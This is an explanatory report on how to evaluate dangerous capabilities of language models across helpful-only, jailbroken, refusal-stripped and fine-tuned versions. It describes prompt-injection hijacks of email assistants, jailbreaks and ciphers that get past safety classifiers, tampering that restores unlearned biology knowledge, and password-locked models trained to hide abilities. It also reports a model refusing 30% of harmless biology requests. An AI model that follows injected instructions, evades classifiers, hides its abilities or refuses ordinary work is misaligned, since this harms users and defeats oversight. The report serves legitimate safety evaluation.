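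|---|---|---|
| As deployed, with every safeguard on | What does an ordinary user get by simply asking? | Whether to release the product, and whether it blocks too many honest requests |
| Without the outer classifiers | How much do the model's own refusals stop? | How far to rely on the classifiers |
| Helpful-only | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? | How strong the safeguards have to be |
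| Jailbroken | How much of that ability can someone reach by prompting, and with how much effort? | Whether to improve the classifiers, the monitoring or the checks on accounts |
| Refusals removed | How much ability is left after an outsider strips the refusals from the weights? | Whether to release the weights |
| Capability-trained | How much more could an attacker teach the model? | Whether to release the weights or sell fine-tuning, and how heavily to guard the weights |
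| Under prompt injection | How often can hidden text take over an honest user's session? | Which tools and permissions to give the model |

It is usually best to test the helpful-only model first. If it can't do a dangerous task even when testers try hard to get its best performance, a jailbreak probably won't do better, because a jailbreak mainly gives access to what the model can already do. Training that adds capabilities could still change the result. If the helpful-only model can do the task, safety depends on the safeguards, and the other tests show how well they work.

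Testing both a helpful-only model and one with its refusals removed is useful because a developer makes the first with its own data and methods, while the second should be a version that an outsider could make. The gap between their scores shows how much the outsider damages the model by removing its refusals. This damage varied widely in Kabir and Tiganj's experiments.

The versions also need different questions. Harmless questions are enough to measure ability, but a deployed model will answer nearly all of them, so they reveal little about its safeguards. To test the safeguards, evaluators need requests that the model should refuse and similar harmless ones that it should answer.

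### Why prompt injection needs a separate result

A prompt-injection test involves an honest user and an outside attacker. For example, the user asks an assistant to summarise some emails, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files. If the assistant obeys in 30 of 200 sessions, its hijack rate is 15%. The evaluator should run the same sessions without the hidden instructions as a baseline, and record whether the assistant still finished the summary.

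That 15% doesn't measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon. Forwarding a file takes no dangerous knowledge, and people who want to misuse a model themselves can type their instructions directly instead of hiding them in an email. A model could follow hidden instructions to leak its user's files yet refuse every request to write malware, or the reverse. The remedies also differ. Making the assistant ask before it sends anything limits what a hijacker can do, but it doesn't prevent dangerous answers.

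The two risks overlap when hidden text tells someone else's agent to do something the model would normally refuse, such as attacking a network. The evaluator has to record separately whether the agent adopted the attacker's goal and whether it refused the harmful act. Writers use "prompt injection" differently, so a report should also state who wrote the injected text.

### When a refusal looks like inability

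Suppose a model gets 200 questions, refuses 150 of them, and answers 40 of the other 50 correctly. Its score is 20% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers and 80% if the evaluator excludes them, but the 50 questions it answered may have been the easy ones.

Neither figure measures the model's ability. Its true score could be anywhere from 20% (40 out of 200), if it would have got all 150 refused questions wrong, to 95% (190 out of 200), if it would have got them all right. Testing a helpful-only version that answers all 200 questions replaces this range with a single score. The released gpt-oss was an extreme case, scoring 0.0 on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer.

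Prompting can also fail to reveal an ability even when the model doesn't visibly refuse. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs a task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, even if nobody has found that prompt. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, if an evaluator pastes a French dictionary into the prompt, a good translation doesn't show that the model knows French.

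To study this gap, researchers trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate much weaker models. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

A little fine-tuning was usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains less information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

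The method worked less well with poor examples. Models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed the weaker model but did not regain their full hidden performance. This matters for evaluations of dangerous abilities, because evaluators may have no expert answers to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this kind of test can't show what a model would gain from tools, from software that lets it work as an agent, or from a very large training run. They had also trained the models to hide the abilities, so abilities that go unnoticed for other reasons may be harder to recover.

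### When a weak jailbreak looks like the limit

Suppose a helpful-only model scores 80% on a dangerous task, and its developer has decided that anything above 70% needs stronger safeguards. The safeguarded version scores 45%, 62% and 77% under three different jailbreaks. An evaluator who tries only the first will report 45%, and one who averages all three will report about 61%. Both results suggest the model is below the limit, but an attacker with the third jailbreak gets 77%.

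For a safety decision, the score of the most effective jailbreak matters more than the average across jailbreaks, which is useful for describing jailbreaks in general. Even the highest score is only a lower bound on what jailbreaks could achieve, because nobody can try every prompt. There are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

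Researchers tested whether fine-tuning could substitute for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. If a short period of fine-tuning reliably recovered at least as much ability as any prompt did, evaluators could use the fine-tuned model's score as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered jailbreaks could recover.

Che and colleagues tried to train knowledge of hazardous biology out of Llama 3 8B using eight "unlearning" methods. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had released, making 65. They attacked each version with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which change the weights or the model's internal signals. The table shows how accurately the original model and the best version from each of four methods answered the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where guessing would score 25%.

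| Version of Llama 3 8B | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting is the clearest example of how a weak attack can make a model seem less capable than it is. The best prompt raised accuracy by only two points, to little better than guessing, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Tampering recovered nearly all of it. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model's writing was often not fluent.

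### How cautious is a fine-tuning test?

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which some of the researchers, who had links to the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the models with prompts they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning did at least as well as these prompts on 60 of the 65 versions.

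The result in 60 of the 65 versions is good evidence that fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate. It is weaker evidence than 65 independent trials would provide, because all the versions came from one small model and most were successive versions produced by the same few methods. In the other five, a prompt recovered more than fine-tuning did, so an evaluator can't treat the fine-tuned score as a guaranteed maximum.

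The original model, which had no erased knowledge to recover, is another exception. The best prompt attack raised its score to 75%, compared with 71% for tampering. The researchers had optimised some prompts on 64 questions from the same test, so the prompts may have helped the model with the question format rather than the biology. Even so, the result is a reason to try good prompts on a model that already answers freely before treating its ordinary score as its best.

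Most of these experiments tested models whose knowledge had been erased, but most deployed models rely on refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine versions of Llama 3 8B, including eight that others had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to tell whether success with one kind of attack predicted success with the other.

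Fine-tuning also can't show how hard a jailbreak would be to find. A hosted model could regain its full ability after 16 fine-tuning updates and still have classifiers that stop nearly every jailbreak prompt. The fine-tuned score estimates what an attacker could get from a successful jailbreak. To estimate the chance of success, evaluators need a separate test against the safeguards in place.

### Which safeguard did the work?

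A request to a hosted model may pass through several safeguards. The model can refuse it, and a company that has built a product on the model may add a filter of its own. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, published in July 2026, calls this whole route the access path and argues that evaluators should test it as a unit while recording which part of it acted. In its notation,

**I = P + (1 − P) × D**

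where I is 1 if the access path intervenes and 0 if it doesn't, P is 1 if the hosted model refuses, and D is 1 if a later filter intervenes. The filter matters only when P is 0, because a request that the model has refused never reaches it.

One experiment used 47 sets of biology requests on matched topics, each with a harmless and a riskier version. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and with two added filters. One filter checked for features of the wording, and the other was a Gemini model acting as moderator. Some counts are calculated from the published rates.

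| Access path | Riskier requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 alone | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 points |
| With the wording filter | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 points |
| With the Gemini moderator | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | 51.1 points |

Both filtered versions passed the test that the study had set in advance, but Opus had refused every risky request before either filter saw it. An evaluator who looked only at the final result would have approved both filters, even though the wording filter changed nothing and the moderator only stopped two additional harmless requests. Those two stops were apparently technical failures, since every valid verdict from the moderator on this path was "allow" and the study counted malformed verdicts as interventions.

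The experiment doesn't show that the filters are useless, because they had nothing left to catch. To test a filter, an evaluator has to give it risky requests that the model would answer, for example by pairing the filter with a helpful-only version of the model. The result for the model and filters together would still matter to a customer of that product.

Adding filters also can't fix a model that refuses too many harmless requests. In a later experiment with 104 new pairs of requests, Opus without any filter refused 92 of the requests it should have refused and 31 of the harmless ones. That is 30% of the harmless requests, and the study's preset limit was 20%.

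Filters that edit an answer instead of blocking it are harder to assess. The study tested whether three families of language model, used as automatic checkers, could tell whether an edit had made an answer more or less risky. They were right between 36.1% and 59.4% of the time, far below the study's required 90%. A label such as "redacted" therefore isn't evidence that the dangerous part is gone.

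These results come from simple filters, one version of Opus, and labels that independent experts had not confirmed, so they can't show how well a large company's production classifiers work. "Uplift" in the title refers to changes in test scores, not help to people. The method of recording each safeguard separately would also apply to stronger systems, but it has little relevance to downloaded weights, since someone running the model privately can leave out the filters.

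### What a report should record

Many of the errors described so far come from missing details. A reader needs at least the following to interpret a score.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, including any changes to them | A reader mistakes an outsider's altered model for the developer's helpful-only version |
| The system prompt and settings, such as thinking effort | A change of settings looks like a change in the model |
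| Each active safeguard, and which one stopped each request | A filter gets the credit for the model's own refusal |
| The tools and the number of attempts | A gain from a web browser looks like a gain from training |
| The elicitation effort, including prompts tried, hours spent and training steps | A low score reflects a lazy search |
| Refusals, wrong answers and technical failures, each counted separately | A refusal looks like inability |
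| The baseline | A reader can't tell whether a gain is over the unmodified model or a willing one |
| The uncertainty | A chance difference looks real |

Reporting elicitation effort matters even when the evaluator worked hard, because trying many prompts and keeping the best one can inflate a score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and the model's true accuracy with each is 80%. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of four points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would be about six points too high on average. The real inflation would be smaller when every prompt is tested on the same questions, because the errors are then partly shared. An evaluator can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

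Keeping the best of ten question formats may have raised Zhu and colleagues' scores slightly in this way, both with and without jailbreaks.

Evaluators can also reduce uncertainty by reporting results for each question. Suppose a helpful-only model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a jailbroken one gets 74. If the report gives only those totals, the 95% confidence interval for the loss in accuracy runs from about −6 to 18 points. If it also records that the jailbroken model missed eight questions the helpful-only model got right, and answered two correctly that the helpful-only model missed, the interval narrows to roughly 0 to 12 points. Comparing the models question by question removes much of the noise. Even then, 100 questions are barely enough to show that the jailbreak reduced accuracy at all.

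A report can include all this without printing the jailbreaks, as Zhu and colleagues' paper does. The developer could then give the full templates to a trusted evaluator who can repeat the test.

### Should a safety case count on jailbreaks doing damage?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In a safety case, a developer might argue that its model has a dangerous ability, but that anyone who jailbreaks it will get answers too poor to be useful. Zhu and colleagues say risk assessments shouldn't discount a jailbroken model's help in this way unless someone has tested that particular model, jailbreak and task.

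Suppose the helpful-only model scores 80%, above the hypothetical 70% limit. If the average jailbreak removes 15% of its accuracy, the jailbroken model scores 68% and appears to pass. If the best jailbreak removes only 2%, it scores 78.4% and fails. Zhu and colleagues found both large and small accuracy losses in the same models.

A jailbreak can get past a developer's classifiers without making the model much less accurate. The strongest automated attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier and lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The versions of that attack that evaded the classifier best lowered accuracy no more than the others did. A few complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the requests through, but they lowered accuracy by about a third.

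The evasion test used only 25 harmful requests, so a rate of 92% means 23 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 99%. That is precise enough for the argument, because one attack that often works and does little damage to the model is enough to defeat a safety case that relies on such damage.

The strongest reply comes from agent tasks, where Zhu and colleagues measured a much larger average loss in performance. A developer could fairly cite a loss measured for one task and one set of jailbreaks. But that figure would hold only until someone adapted a jailbreak to the task, and one simple cipher barely reduced the agent's performance. It would be safer to assume that a successful jailbreak gives access to everything the helpful-only model can do, and to treat any measured loss as an extra safety margin.

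### What official guidance asks for

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

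Developers who sign the Code commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and lighter tests at chosen points throughout its life, such as when they give more users access or let the model use more computing power per answer. They must also describe in advance which safeguards they would need at each tier of risk. The helpful-only test is well suited to this because it shows what the safeguards have to hold back.

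The Code covers models rather than finished products, but assessments should also consider the system around the model, other software that people may foreseeably connect to it, and the computing power available when it runs, because these affect the model's risk. This is close to the access-path argument. Signatories should also cooperate with the companies that modify their models and look at what other models on the market can do, which they would need to know to judge marginal risk.

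An assessment can go out of date, so the Code requires signatories to review their safety framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One listed reason is that a safeguard has become much less effective. A newly published jailbreak that gets past a company's classifiers would presumably qualify.

In the United States, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers models that are highly capable at dangerous tasks or that someone could "easily" modify to become so. A model therefore isn't exempt just because it normally refuses dangerous requests. The guidance concerns marginal risk, and its seven objectives include measuring that risk before deployment, reducing it, and protecting the model from unauthorised access. Developers can decide how to meet these objectives.

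The document calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that few techniques exist for checking them under real conditions. It also warns that tests can overstate risk, because a simple benchmark may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests fail to confirm, and because an attacker may need equipment or materials that no model can supply. A helpful-only model's high score on multiple-choice questions therefore justifies further tests but does not prove that the model is dangerous.

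NIST's guidance, a second draft of voluntary guidelines, has less force than the EU Code. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments on the draft until March 15, 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### What developers have done

Casper and colleagues found that few developers of open-weight models reported tests of altered versions in 2025. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before the earlier releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

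Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to use superficial protections to do well on evaluations. For example, a developer could improve its results by training the model to refuse more often, even if an outsider could undo that training in minutes.

Shared tools would help, and Casper and colleagues describe two, including Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit. But researchers measure an attack's size in different units, including training steps, tokens, computing power and human effort, so it's hard to compare models' resistance. Like fine-tuning, compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware or merging it with another model can weaken its safeguards, but few researchers have studied these changes as deliberate attacks.

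Developers of closed models have shown they can make some of the comparisons in the table of versions. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have used helpful-only versions as baselines. Zhu and colleagues also measured evasion and ability separately. They used the deployed classifier to score jailbroken exchanges about harmful requests, and they tested accuracy on harmless questions. This lets evaluators tell whether a jailbreak fails because the classifier stops it or because the model can no longer answer well.

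### Does worst-case fine-tuning exaggerate the risk of a closed model?

Outsiders can't normally change a closed model's weights, so its developer may object that a test based on unrestricted fine-tuning simulates an attack that won't happen. NIST's guidance partly supports this objection, since it treats misuse risk as dependent on both the model and what attackers can actually do. Overestimating the risk also does harm, because a developer might delay a useful model or train it to refuse more. Much of that harm would fall on honest users, like the biologists whose harmless questions Opus refused.

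Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do anything to the model that the user of an open-weight model can, and a group able to steal weights from a leading company could probably afford to fine-tune them. A fine-tuning test shows how bad such a theft would be, which helps a developer decide how much to spend on security. But the test doesn't measure how likely theft is, and theft is a separate risk from misuse by ordinary customers, so evaluators should report the two separately.

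Fine-tuning services are another possible route to misuse, though a less available one now that OpenAI is closing its own. Where a company sells fine-tuning, evaluators can test what customers could do by submitting training jobs through the service with its checks on. Testing with unrestricted fine-tuning would overstate that risk unless the checks are easy to bypass.

Che and colleagues' results suggest a reason to test fine-tuned versions even if nobody outside the developer gets the weights. If a short fine-tuning run recovers an ability, a prompt that nobody has found yet might recover it too, so the test can serve as a warning about future jailbreaks, which threaten every hosted model. Their evidence comes from one small model, so it supports using fine-tuning as a warning more than relying on the exact score.

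The objection is therefore weak against refusal removal and stronger against capability training. Removing refusals mostly exposes abilities the model already has, and some jailbreaks give access to nearly all of them. A developer should count these abilities as part of a closed model's risk even if no one can fine-tune it. Capability training may add knowledge or skills that a prompt can't draw out, so its results belong in a separate estimate of the risk if the weights were stolen or a fine-tuning service allowed such training. If the developer decides to publish the weights, that estimate becomes part of the model's ordinary risk.
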